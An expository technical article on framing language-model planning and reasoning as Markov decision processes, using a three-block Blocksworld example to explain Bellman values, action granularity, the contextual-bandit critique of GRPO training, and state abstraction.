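# Markov decision processes as the formal setting for planning and search with language models

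## Markov decision processes and what it means to plan in one

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical description of a task in which an agent makes a series of decisions. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. It then receives a reward and moves to the next state, which may depend partly on chance. The idea was developed in the 1950s, in work on production, inventories and control. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial and error, later adopted it as its basic model. Researchers who ask a language model to plan usually formulate the task as an MDP too.

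*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, the model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. This description doesn't include goals or consequences. Calling the output a plan requires first specifying the possible situations, the moves each one allows and what counts as success, and an MDP is a way to specify them.

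Richard Bellman's *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957) ends with the example of a factory machine that has k possible sources of failure. The state is a list of k numbers, each counting the items the machine has made since someone last examined that source. At every stage the operator can keep producing, inspect a part or replace one. Each choice has a cost and changes the odds of what happens next, and the operator wants the lowest expected cost per item. The operator doesn't need the machine's service log, because the k counters contain everything in it that matters for the decision.

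### The definition

An MDP has these parts:

- a set S of states, one of which, s₀, is the initial state;
- for each state s, a set A(s) of available actions;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function r(s, a, s′), a single number for each such step;
- a horizon, meaning a fixed number of steps, or a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

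The Markov property means that rewards and transition probabilities depend on the past only through the present state and action (Puterman and Chan, 2022, *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*). Once these are known, the earlier past adds nothing to the prediction of the next state and reward. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), calls the property "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state" in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Almost any task can satisfy it if whoever defines the state includes enough information.

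A scheduling problem in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control* (Bertsekas, 2019) shows what happens when the state records too little. One machine must perform four operations, and the cost of setting up each operation depends on which one came just before. Two of the operations can come first in either order. Both orders leave the same two operations to perform, but the cheapest way to finish costs 5 after one order and 3 after the other. A state that listed only the completed operations would not distinguish these two situations, so Bertsekas's graph represents them as separate states.

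### Three blocks on a table

Blocksworld is a toy domain in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, grant that it has little direct practical significance, but its clarity has made it the most frequently used example in the AI planning literature since the 1960s. The running example here is a Blocksworld problem with three blocks. At the start, C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C.

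The hand holds one block at a time and can perform four actions. It can pick up a block from the table, unstack a block from the one beneath it, put the held block down on the table, or stack the held block on another block. Picking up and unstacking require an empty hand and a block with nothing on top of it. Stacking requires that the block underneath have nothing else on top of it.

These rules allow 22 states. The hand is empty in 13 of them: one with all three blocks on the table, six with a tower of two beside a single block, and six with a tower of three. The hand holds a block in the other nine, because any of the three blocks can be held and the other two can be arranged in three ways (side by side, or either one on top of the other). Only one of the 22 states satisfies the goal.

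The shortest plan has six actions: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B. Six is the minimum because C has to come off A, B has to go onto C, and A has to go onto B, and each of these moves takes one action to lift the block and one to release it.

### Policies, returns and values

A policy is a rule giving the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Puterman and Chan also allow policies that depend on the history, the full record of what has happened so far. A language model that reads its whole transcript before choosing an action is, in general, a history-dependent policy. Puterman and Chan note that, under the usual criteria, a true MDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and chooses without randomness, so using the history brings no advantage there.

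The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, discounted if the problem says so:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The value of a state under a policy, Vπ(s), is the expected return for an agent that starts in s and follows π. The action value Qπ(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. V∗ and Q∗ are the highest values that any policy can reach. An agent that knows Q∗ does not need to look ahead, because it can take the action with the highest Q∗ value in its current state.

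Bellman's central observation was that one can find these best values without comparing whole sequences of decisions. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, states it as the principle of optimality: whatever the first decisions were, the remaining ones must form an optimal policy for the state that those first decisions produced. Bertsekas gives a driver's version. If the fastest route from Los Angeles to Boston passes through Chicago, then its second half is also the fastest route from Chicago to Boston. In symbols this becomes the Bellman optimality equation:

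V∗(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γV∗(s′) )

The value of a state is the immediate reward for taking the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states that action may lead to.

This equation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the return is a sum, so it splits into a first reward and a remainder of the same form, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. The second is the Markov property. The equation can replace the remainder with V∗(s′) only if the best expected remainder depends on s′ alone. In the scheduling problem, if the state did not record the order of the first two operations, V∗(s′) would have no single correct value, since it could be 5 or 3 depending on that order.

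Additivity is easier to overlook. Puterman and Chan mention a football coach near the end of a game, who may gamble when behind and play safe when ahead. Suppose each state records the field position and the clock, and the reward is the points scored on each play. A coach who wants to win, and not just to maximise expected points, can't value a position without knowing the score, which is the reward already collected. The best continuation then depends on the past, and the equation doesn't hold. One can repair this model by adding the score to the state and giving a reward only for winning.

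### Working backwards from the goal

Suppose the reward is 1 for the action that reaches the goal and 0 for every other action, γ is 0.9, and the task stops at the goal. The goal state then has value 0, because no further reward can follow. The table lists every action the rules allow in each of the last three states of the shortest plan, starting with the last.

| State | Action | Leads to | Q∗ |
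|---|---|---|---|
| A in hand, B on C | stack A on B | goal | 1 |
| A in hand, B on C | put A down | A on table, B on C | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| A on table, B on C | pick up A | A in hand, B on C | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| A on table, B on C | unstack B from C | B in hand, A and C on table | 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 |
| B in hand, A and C on table | stack B on C | A on table, B on C | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| B in hand, A and C on table | stack B on A | B on A, C on table | 0.9 × 0.729 ≈ 0.656 |
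| B in hand, A and C on table | put B down | all three on table | 0.9 × 0.729 ≈ 0.656 |

The best entries give the three states the values 1, 0.9 and 0.81. (The last two rows contain 0.729 because both of those states are four actions from the goal.) Each earlier step of the plan multiplies the value by another 0.9, so the start has a value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Puterman and Chan point out that discounting is equivalent to a process that may stop at random after each step. If something interrupts the hand with probability 0.1 after every action, 0.59 is the chance that it reaches the sixth action.

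A state that meets more of the goal's conditions does not always have a higher value. Suppose the hand starts by picking up B and stacking it on C, which is still on A. Half of the goal now holds, but the hand must take the tower apart again before it can reach A. The goal is now eight actions away, and the value has fallen from 0.59 to 0.48. Putting A on B early does not help either, because with A on B and C on the table, the goal is six actions away, the same as at the start. A score that counted satisfied conditions would rank both of these states above the start.

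The same equation applies when outcomes are random. Suppose stacking A on B works only four times in five, and otherwise A drops onto the table. Let x be the value of having A in hand with B on C. A drop leads back to the state just before, which is now worth 0.9x, so x = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9x, which gives x ≈ 0.955. The fixed list of six actions now fails one time in five, whereas a policy also covers the state after a drop, where the action is to pick A up and try again.

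### Goal tests as a special case

Classical AI planning usually doesn't use probabilities or rewards. Helmert's lecture slides in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) define a search problem by its states, an initial state, a set of goal states, and actions with their costs and transitions. Such a problem is easy to turn into an MDP. Each action leads to its one successor with probability 1. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches a state that passes the goal test, which checks whether the state satisfies the goal. Goal states become what the textbook section *Decision Processes* calls stopping or absorbing states, which no action can leave and which yield no further reward. Otherwise, the hand could lift A off B and put it back forever, collecting a new reward every second action.

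With these choices, and a discount below 1, a state that lies d actions from the goal has value γ to the power d − 1, and a state from which the goal can't be reached has value 0, so the shortest plan has the highest value. With γ = 1, a plan of six actions and a plan of sixty would both return 1. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes an exercise on this problem, in which a designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discount, and finds that it never gets any faster. Giving a reward of −1 for every action instead would also favour short plans, and it turns the task into a search for the shortest path through a graph. Bertsekas shows that any deterministic problem with finitely many states and a finite horizon is equivalent to a shortest-path problem.

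A plan in the everyday sense, a list of actions, is enough when actions have certain outcomes. Bellman observed that deterministic processes can be described by sequences of actions or by rules for choosing them, but that comparing whole sequences becomes "virtually impossible" once outcomes are random.

### Planning and learning

Different fields use the word "planning" in different ways. Sutton and Barto use it for any computation that takes a model of the environment and produces or improves a policy. By "model" they mean anything an agent can use to predict the next state and reward. Work on language models usually calls the part that predicts the next state a world model. A model may list all outcomes with their probabilities, or it may only produce one sample at a time. Models that only produce samples are often much easier to build. For example, a few lines of code can simulate rolling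 a dozen dice, but working out the probability of every total takes more care.

Planning and reinforcement learning both improve behaviour from experience. A planner simulates that experience with a model, while a learner gets it by acting in the environment. The two can otherwise use nearly the same algorithm, including the rule that updates the values.

Sutton and Barto combine learning and planning in a maze with 47 states and a reward of 1 at the exit. Their agent learns from each real step, stores what happened as a model, and then replays simulated steps from that model before it moves again. With no simulated steps, it needed about 25 trips through the maze to reach near-optimal behaviour. With five per real step it needed about five trips, and with fifty it needed only three. The maze favours planning a little because it never changes and has no randomness, so whatever the agent stored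 was correct. Sutton and Barto warn that when the model is wrong, planning is likely to compute a worse policy.

Even a perfect model doesn't guarantee a solution. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, solving the Bellman equation directly requires accurately known dynamics, enough computation and states with the Markov property, and real tasks rarely meet all three conditions. Backgammon has known dynamics and Markov states, but it has about 10²⁰ of those states. The number of states in Blocksworld also grows quickly, reaching about 105 million with ten blocks, including states with a block in the hand. Practical planners therefore examine only some possible futures, usually by growing a tree of them from the current state, and estimate the rest.

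A short program can supply every part of the MDP for three blocks. With a language model, the designer has to choose each part, and solving the Bellman equation gives the best policy for the problem as specified, even if it is badly posed. The state could be the whole transcript or a short description such as "A in hand, B on C", and the designer must also decide how to handle any part of the situation that is hidden. The actions could be single tokens or verbs like "unstack". The next state could come from a simulator or from the language model's own guess, and the designer must also decide what supplies the reward.

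## Turning a language task into states and actions

A designer who writes a language task as an MDP has to decide what counts as one action, and the task rarely determines this. Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* that a "reasoning step" can mean a single token, a coherent step such as a deduction, or an entire response. The choice changes the MDP's states, horizon and branching factor (the number of actions available in a state), as well as what a score on unfinished work means.

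### One blocks problem written four ways

Suppose a prompt describes the three blocks, the rules and the goal, and asks a language model for a plan. The table gives four versions of this task.

| One action | State | Transition | Horizon | Branching factor | What a score partway means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A token | The prompt and the tokens so far | The token joins the end of the text | About 27 for the shortest plan | About 128,000 | The chance that this text will end as a correct plan |
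| A thought | The prompt and the thoughts so far | The thought joins the end of the text | Depends on where one thought stops | Too large to list | Whether the reasoning is sound so far, or its chance of ending well |
| A domain action | The arrangement of blocks and hand | The rules give the new arrangement | 6 for the shortest plan | 1 to 3 | How far away the goal is |
| A whole plan | The current plan and any feedback on it | A revised plan replaces the old one | One per attempt | Too large to list | How good a complete plan is |

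The token version is the default in training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as all the text so far and the action as the next token. The episode ends when the model produces an end token or reaches a length limit. The discount is usually 1. The vocabulary of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has about 128,000 tokens. Written one action per line, the six-action plan has 21 words, so it takes 27 tokens if each word, each line break and the end token count as one. There are about 10¹³⁸ texts of that length. Most of the 27 choices have no effect on the blocks. In "stack B on C", the word "on" is the only sensible continuation, but the final letter matters because stacking B on A instead would make the plan two actions longer. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, points out that the transition in this version is trivial,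 since it only appends a token, and that "all content is in the policy".

Wang (2025), in *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning*, defines the state as sₜ = (Q, R₁, …, Rₜ₋₁), where Q is the question and each R is a reasoning step, or thought. The action is the next step Rₜ, which is appended to the old state to form the new one. The best-known search method of this kind is Tree of Thoughts, which proposes several next thoughts, scores them and goes back to an earlier one if a line of reasoning looks bad. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, defines a thought as a run of tokens up to some stopping condition, such as a line break. Under this definition, the number of thoughts is a poor measure of progress, because one thought can accomplish much more than another. For example, "C is on A, so C has to move first" moves no blocks, while "unstack C and put it down"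 covers two actions. Sharon mentions a system in which one thought may be anything from a single step to the whole rest of the solution.

With domain actions, the state is one of the 22 arrangements from the previous section, and there are 42 legal state-action pairs. From the start, the rules allow 142 sequences of six actions, and exactly one of them reaches the goal. The language model still produces tokens, but a program treats "unstack C from A" as one action. Many text environments impose this unit anyway. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that they execute a command only once it is complete, so "stack A on" changes nothing. The designer can still choose how much one action covers. Sharon's Blocksworld example treats lifting a block and placing it as one action, which would cut the shortest plan here from six actions to three.

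The last version treats a complete plan as one action. If the model gets only one attempt, the horizon is 1. If it can revise, the search moves between complete plans. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems whose search trees have complete solutions as nodes and rewrites as edges. Suppose the model's first plan is to pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B. A checker reports that the third action fails because C is on A. The model can repair the plan by adding "unstack C from A" and "put C down" at the start.

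The right score for this faulty plan depends on the level at which the MDP is defined. As a text, the plan deserves a fairly high score because it is one insertion away from a correct plan. But once a planner has carried out its first two actions, the resulting state deserves a low score, because those actions are the detour from the previous section and leave the goal eight actions away. An evaluator built for one of these MDPs would therefore give misleading scores in a search through the other.

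Neither revising a complete solution nor building one step by step is always better. Sharon notes that revision works from the whole solution and takes less computation, but often can't fix a first attempt that is fundamentally wrong. Building a plan step by step requires judging unfinished work, but it keeps other beginnings available. Wei and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in step size, where smaller steps allow more precise guidance but make the tree larger.

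### How other tasks become MDPs

The same choices arise in many tasks besides Blocksworld. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) describes eleven kinds of task in a common form, with states, actions, transitions and rewards. These are the main ones.

| Task | State | Action | Transition | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied tasks in text, such as a simulated household | Positions and conditions of the agent and objects | A command that the current state allows | Normally deterministic | 1 for reaching the goal |
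| Puzzles and games | The board, or the numbers left to combine | A legal move | Deterministic | 1 for solving or winning |
| Web navigation | A web page, sometimes with hidden site data | A click, a form entry or a menu choice | Deterministic or changing | 1 for reaching the goal, such as ordering the right product |
| Reasoning | The problem and the thoughts so far | The next thought | Appending | 1 for the correct answer |
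| Tool use | The task description and the actions so far | A tool call with its arguments | Appending | 1 for completing the task |
| Code generation | The problem and the tokens so far | The next token | Appending | Share of tests the finished program passes |
| Goal-oriented dialogue | The conversation so far | An intent, such as appealing to logic | Depends on the user's reply | 1 for achieving the aim of the conversation |

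Li separates concrete domains such as chess, where the states and actions exist before anyone writes an MDP, from abstract ones such as reasoning, where the designer has to invent them. Li's survey includes several versions for reasoning. In one, the action is to ask a sub-question of the original problem, and a language model's answer supplies the transition. In another, the model can look things up with a tool while it reasons, so the state also has to include what the tool returned.

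The classification is not always consistent. Li's table lists dialogue as having changing transitions, but a later discussion gives it as an example of a deterministic environment. The table seems right, since an action such as appealing to logic doesn't determine what the other person will say.

Li also records whether an agent can undo its actions, which matters a lot for search. A program can delete a line of reasoning and try another, but it can't take back something it has said to a user, and actions in some household or robot tasks may also be irreversible. When actions can't be undone, a planner has to explore alternatives in a simulation or give up exploring them.

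Li concedes that the formalism "may feel excessive" to readers interested in one particular framework, and gives Tree of Thoughts as a method that is easier to understand without it. Li also says the full definition adds overhead for finding a path through a graph, because the edges already contain the actions and transitions. The main benefit of the formalism is that it makes systems easier to compare. Two systems may both be described as searching over "steps", and writing down their states and actions shows whether they differ in their search algorithm or only in how a step is defined.

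### Searching among the model's own suggestions

When the actions are thoughts, the set A(s) of actions available in a state is too large to list. Sharon estimates that there are about |V| to the power ℓ possible thoughts, where |V| is the vocabulary size and ℓ is the thought's length in tokens. For ten tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is about 10⁵¹. The usual solution is to have the language model generate a few candidates and ignore the rest. Sharon compares this to partial expansion in classical search, where an algorithm generates only some of the possible next states.

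Sampling actions from the model can leave the correct one out of the search. Suppose the correct next action has a probability of 0.05 under the model. Five independent samples will all miss it with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The program would need 59 samples to have a 95% chance of drawing it at least once. The chance of a miss also grows with the number of necessary actions in a plan. If each of six necessary actions has a probability of 0.5, five samples per step will miss any given one only 3% of the time, but the chance of missing at least one of the six is 17%.

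Search can only choose among the actions the model proposes, so a better evaluator can't make up for a missing one. At the start of the blocks problem there are two legal actions, "unstack C from A" and "pick up B". A model might well favor "pick up B", because the goal is to have B on C. If every sample at the start is "pick up B", the best remaining plan has eight actions: pick up B, put it back, then carry out the original six. With the reward and discount from the previous section, a perfect search of this reduced tree would give the start a value of 0.48, when the true value is 0.59.

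Candidates sampled independently often repeat one another. A program can instead ask for five different options in one response, which Li notes helps avoid duplicates when the choices are limited, as with words in a crossword. Sharon warns that such lists often contain less real variety than independent samples, because models trained to follow instructions tend to return to a few likely lines of reasoning. A program can also restrict the output. Yang and colleagues describe methods that block any token that would break a required grammar, and a simulator can reject actions that are well formed but illegal in the current state.

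Sharon's Blocksworld example shows a simulator filtering a model's suggested moves. The blocks begin in a tower with A on B and B on C, and the goal is to have C on B. After two moves, A is on the table and B is on A. The model then suggests three moves: A onto C, C onto B, and B onto the table. The simulator rejects the first because B is on top of A. The second reaches the goal, and the third is legal but does not reach it. If the model had not suggested the second move, the simulator could not have added it.

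In a domain with few legal actions, a program can list them all. Sharon's table of twelve search implementations includes two for Blocksworld, one that enumerates the actions and one that samples them. With sampling, expanding the same state twice can produce different candidate actions, so failing to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists.

### The contextual bandit objection

A contextual bandit is a decision problem with a single step. The agent sees a context, picks an option (called an arm) and receives a reward, and its choice doesn't affect the next context. One example is a website choosing a headline for each visitor. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that a popular method of training language models to reason, which researchers describe as an MDP, is actually a contextual bandit.

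They argue in four steps against the token version of the MDP that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1 with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

1. Each state is only the prompt plus the actions taken so far. Appending a token always has the same result, and nothing outside the text changes.
2. The reward comes at the end, when a verifier checks the finished response and returns 1 or 0.
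3. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and assigns the resulting number, called the advantage, to every token in that response.
4. The training therefore never asks how promising any intermediate state was. The prompt is the context, the whole response is the arm, and the verifier's result is the payoff.

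Suppose the model writes five plans for the blocks problem and only one is correct. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so every token of the correct plan gets an advantage of 2 and every token of the other plans gets −0.5. If a plan correctly unstacks C and puts it down before making a mistake, the tokens for those correct actions also get −0.5.

Samineni and colleagues then simplify the GRPO objective. They drop the term that keeps the new model close to a reference model, and assume each update is too small to trigger the algorithm's limit on large changes. The simplified objective raises the probability of tokens in correct responses and lowers the probability of tokens in incorrect ones. This is close to filtered supervised fine-tuning, which samples responses from the current model, sorts them with a verifier, and trains the model towards the correct responses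 and away from the incorrect ones.

The comparison used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Model | Test | GRPO | Filtered fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | 55.87 | 55.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 78.24 | 76.37 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM8K | 82.4 | 83.7 |
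| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 92.1 | 91.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Countdown | 37.73 | 37.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 71.43 | 65.89 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Countdown | 55.96 | 54.91 |

On GSM8K the methods are within two points of each other, but GRPO is ahead by more than five points on Countdown with the 1.5B Qwen model. On MATH-500, a harder set of maths problems, the Llama-3.2-3B model trained on GSM8K scored 34.0 with GRPO and 49.4 with filtered fine-tuning. Samineni and colleagues call this advantage slight, but 15 points is a large difference between two methods that are supposed to be equivalent. The results support the claim that the simpler method is competitive, but they don't establish that both methods learn the same thing.

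Another comparison bears more directly on the bandit claim. Samineni and colleagues also trained the two larger models with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate the value of each partial response. The PPO-trained models scored 81.9 and 91.8 on GSM8K, both slightly below their GRPO counterparts, so estimating the value of partial responses brought no visible gain, at least on these problems.

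The even split can also make wrong answers longer. GRPO divides a response's advantage by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. When Samineni and colleagues trained a model on Countdown, its wrong answers became much longer under GRPO and under filtered fine-tuning that used incorrect responses. With fine-tuning on correct responses alone, wrong and correct answers stayed about equally long. They conclude that responses can grow because of how the algorithm distributes the reward, although some researchers take this growth as a sign that the model is learning to think.

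### Where the sequence comes back

An MDP can be useful even when transitions are deterministic, as they are in Blocksworld. If an agent treated the 142 six-action sequences as separate bandit arms, trying one would give it no information about the others. The Bellman equation is more efficient because many sequences pass through the same few states, and it requires only one value for each state.

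In the token version, two texts that have diverged never become the same state again, but they can share a beginning. Each beginning has a value, which is the chance that the model will go on to finish correctly. For any reasonable model, "unstack C from A, put C down" has a higher value than "pick up B, stack B on C". GRPO ignores this difference, although the MDP contains it, because GRPO splits credit evenly across tokens. The objection of Samineni and colleagues is therefore strongest as a criticism of how one family of algorithms uses the MDP. Ke and colleagues similarly distinguish earlier training on human feedback, which they describe as multi-step reinforcement learning over tokens, from the one-step reinforcement learning used for R1.

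Even GRPO may recover some of the lost structure. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that when responses in a group begin with the same tokens, the algorithm implicitly scores that shared beginning by the average result of those responses. Suppose the correct plan and one incorrect plan of the five above begin with "unstack C from A", while the other three begin with "pick up B". If all five are equally long, the tokens of the good first action get an average advantage of 0.75, and those of the bad one get −0.5. This requires responses to share beginnings, so the paper also measured the overlap in real training runs, with groups of six and of 36 responses. Overlap increased sharply as the reward levelled off. GRPO therefore assigns some step-level credit in practice, but less of it early in training.

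A program can also estimate the value of a partial answer by sampling. It stops after "put C down", samples ten continuations and counts how many are correct. If seven are, the estimate is 0.7. Search while the model is answering depends on comparing such estimates, whether they come from continuations or from an evaluator, so that search isn't a bandit problem, however the training algorithm distributed its reward. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that feeding the same text back into a model doesn't restore its exact internal state, which can add noise to the estimates. It also doesn't restore anything outside the text, so if the agent has changed a file, returning to an earlier point in the transcript won't undo the change.

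Tools challenge the objection more fundamentally, because the next state no longer depends only on what the model wrote. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes this as oₜ₊₁ ~ P_env(· | hₜ, aₜ), where the environment draws the next observation o given the history h and the model's latest output a. *Turn-PPO* (2025) notes that in the token version, the state grows by one token at a time within a response, and then a whole block of text arrives from outside. *Agent-R1* (2025) therefore treats each round of interaction as the basic action. *SeeUPO* (2026) explains that if a whole response is one action, a single-turn task is a contextual bandit and a multi-turn task is a standard MDP. In the earlier example where A sometimes falls, a model that sees the result of each action can recover, unlike one that writes its whole plan in advance.

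Tools don't change how training distributes the reward, however. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) describes multi-turn training in which the environment supplies real transitions, yet GRPO gives every token in the trajectory the same advantage. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. Zhang cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If every token gets the same advantage, a wrong tool call in turn 3 receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. In a survey that runs to July 2026, Zhang counts 56 methods for assigning credit within a trajectory, 31 of which cover agents that act over several turns.

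### Is it an MDP or just a search problem?

Most work on tree search with language models doesn't involve tools that behave unpredictably. Wei and colleagues observe that in these systems the environment is the growing text, and each reasoning step leads to exactly one next state. They call this a planning formulation, "not stochastic MDP". It still counts as an MDP, since an MDP may have deterministic transitions, but the averaging over possible outcomes that separates an MDP from an ordinary search problem is unnecessary.

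Sharon describes Tree of Thoughts in the older vocabulary of heuristic search. The prompt is the initial state, the model proposes the successors, and the search stops when a state passes a goal test. Each node has a cost g for the path so far and a heuristic estimate h of the remaining cost. A search algorithm such as A* expands the node with the lowest g + h.

The word "value" can hide whether higher or lower numbers are better. In most of these systems, h estimates the chance of success, so higher is better, while for g lower is better. Suppose two partial plans each contain two actions, and the evaluator gives them success chances of 0.9 and 0.1. The sums are 2.9 and 2.1, so an algorithm that looks for the lowest sum would choose the plan that is likely to fail. Sharon suggests converting the chance into a cost, for example with −log(h), which gives about 0.1 and 2.3 and puts the promising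 plan first. The sum still mixes units unless g is also a log-probability, because −log(h) does not count actions.

The older vocabulary also makes clear which guarantees have been lost. A* is guaranteed to find the lowest-cost plan if the heuristic h never overestimates the remaining cost. Sharon found no implementation that calculates h from an explicit model of the domain; those that use a heuristic get it from a language model or another learned estimator. Two systems, ToolChain* and Q*, run A* itself on language-model reasoning, but their heuristics are estimated, so the guarantee no longer applies.

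For a puzzle with certain outcomes and a clear goal, then, heuristic search is the more informative description. The MDP becomes useful when an action can have several results, when the reward is more than a goal test, or when the same formulation has to serve for training as well as search. It can also be useful when the puzzle's own outcomes are certain. Yang and colleagues attribute all the randomness in the token version to the model's choice of token, but Sharon treats the search program and the language model as separate components. The program's action is to request another suggestion at some point in the tree, and the model's answer is the random result, so deciding where to make the next call is a decision under uncertainty.

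Both descriptions work better when the search can recognise a state it has seen before. Sharon distinguishes the problem graph, whose nodes are arrangements of blocks, from the tree of thoughts, whose nodes are texts. The 142 six-action sequences from the start end in at most 13 arrangements, because the hand is always empty after an even number of actions. A search that compares only texts treats them as 142 different results and may repeat the same work in many branches. Sharon lists reliable detection of such duplicates as an open problem. A short program can replay block moves and compare the resulting arrangements, but it is much less clear what a program should compare in two half-finished prose arguments.

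## What a written state must contain

A designer who isn't sure what the state of a language task should contain can include the whole history, meaning the prompt and every action and observation so far. The Markov property then holds trivially, because nothing from the past is left out that could improve a prediction. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) note in *The Markovian Thinker* that the usual token-level MDP has the property for this reason, and that its state grows without limit as the model writes.

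This growth increases computation. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, relates each new token to every earlier one, so the total computation rises with the square of the text's length. The growth also slows learning because every path becomes a separate state. The table extends the earlier count for the blocks problem to other lengths, assuming the task does not stop at the goal.

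| Actions so far | Possible histories | Arrangements they end in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 26 | 9 |
| 6 | 142 | 13 |
| 10 | 4,366 | 13 |
| 20 | about 23 million | 13 |

Of the 142 histories with six actions, 34 end with all three blocks on the table, and the best next action after each of these is to pick up B. An agent that kept a lookup table of histories would have to learn this separately for each of the 34. A language model can respond to a new history much as it did to a similar one, but it has to learn from examples which histories lead to the same situation. A description in terms of the 22 states already groups those histories together.

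### When a shorter description is enough

The theory of state abstraction studies when a planner can replace detailed states with fewer, coarser ones. An abstraction is a function φ that assigns a coarse state to each detailed state. For a language agent, the detailed states are histories and the coarse ones are compact states, such as "A in hand, B on C". The survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) gives a strict condition for merging. Applied to histories, it allows h₁ and h₂ to share a compact state only if two things hold for every action a:

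- The reward is the same: R(h₁, a) = R(h₂, a).
- The chance of reaching each compact state is the same: Σ P(h′ | h₁, a) = Σ P(h′ | h₂, a), where both sums run over all histories h′ that belong to that compact state.

A compact state is sufficient if, once it is known, the rest of the history makes no difference to what happens next. The arrangement of blocks and hand is sufficient because, whatever the hand did earlier, the same arrangement allows the same actions, and each action brings the same reward and next arrangement.

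Weaker conditions permit more merging. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, distinguish five kinds of abstraction by what the merged states must have in common:

- the rewards and transitions, as above;
- the action values under every policy;
- the best action values, Q∗;
- the best action and its value;
- the best action alone.

*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, a second paper by the same three researchers, Walsh, Li and Littman, summarises the results. With any of the first four kinds, a planner that solves the merged problem gets a policy that is also optimal in the original one. If the merged states share only their best action, the planner can get a policy that is not optimal in the original problem.

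The blocks problem shows how that last result can happen, even though the best action seems to be all an agent needs. In one state, B is on A, C is on the table, and the goal is four actions away. In another, B is on C, C is on A, and the goal is eight actions away. The best action in both is to unstack B. Suppose a summary records only "unstack B next" in both cases, and a planner treats them as one state that is equally likely to be either. With the reward and discount used so far, the planner values the merged state at about 0.61, although the true values are 0.73 and 0.48.

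Suppose the hand holds B while C is on A. The right move is to put B down, which is worth 0.53. Stacking B on C leads to the merged state, so the planner values that move at 0.9 × 0.61, or 0.55, and chooses it instead. It then unstacks B, as the summary recommends, which returns it to the original state, and it repeats these two actions forever. A summary that gives only the next action can be enough for an agent that only has to act, but a planner also needs the value of the state.

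Two situations described in ordinary prose rarely match exactly, so strict conditions may allow hardly any states to be merged. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies merging states that are only similar and shows that the resulting loss of performance is bounded.

### Two ways a summary fails

A summary can merge situations that need different actions. For example, "the hand is empty, B is on the table, and nothing is on top of B or C" is true both at the start, where the hand must unstack C from A, and when all three blocks are on the table, where the hand must pick up B. No fixed rule based only on this summary can solve the problem. If the rule is to pick up B, then from the start the hand can only put B back or stack it on C, and neither gets A free. If the rule is to lift C, the hand can clear A and put C down, but it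 never picks up B. A rule that chose between the two at random would eventually succeed. If the two situations came up equally often, an evaluator based only on this summary would score both at about 0.66, when the true values are 0.59 and 0.73.

The fault is easy to overlook because every statement in the summary is true. The summary leaves out what C is resting on, and nothing in the text indicates that something is missing.

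The opposite failure is to write the same situation in several ways. "B on C, A on the table" and "A stands alone, and C has B on top of it" describe the same arrangement. Even with a fixed phrase for each block, a program can list three blocks in six orders. Each wording is still a sufficient state, so a perfect planner would plan just as well. But a real search may repeat its work, as with the duplicate texts in the previous section, and divide its statistics among six nodes. A language model may also propose a good action for one wording and a poor one for another. For blocks, this is easy to fix by having a program write every state in one standard form, such as listing the blocks in alphabetical order.

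The two failures need opposite corrections. Adding detail separates situations that a summary had merged, but it can also split one situation into several states, because the text describing it has more ways to vary. This splitting is most extreme when the state is the full history.

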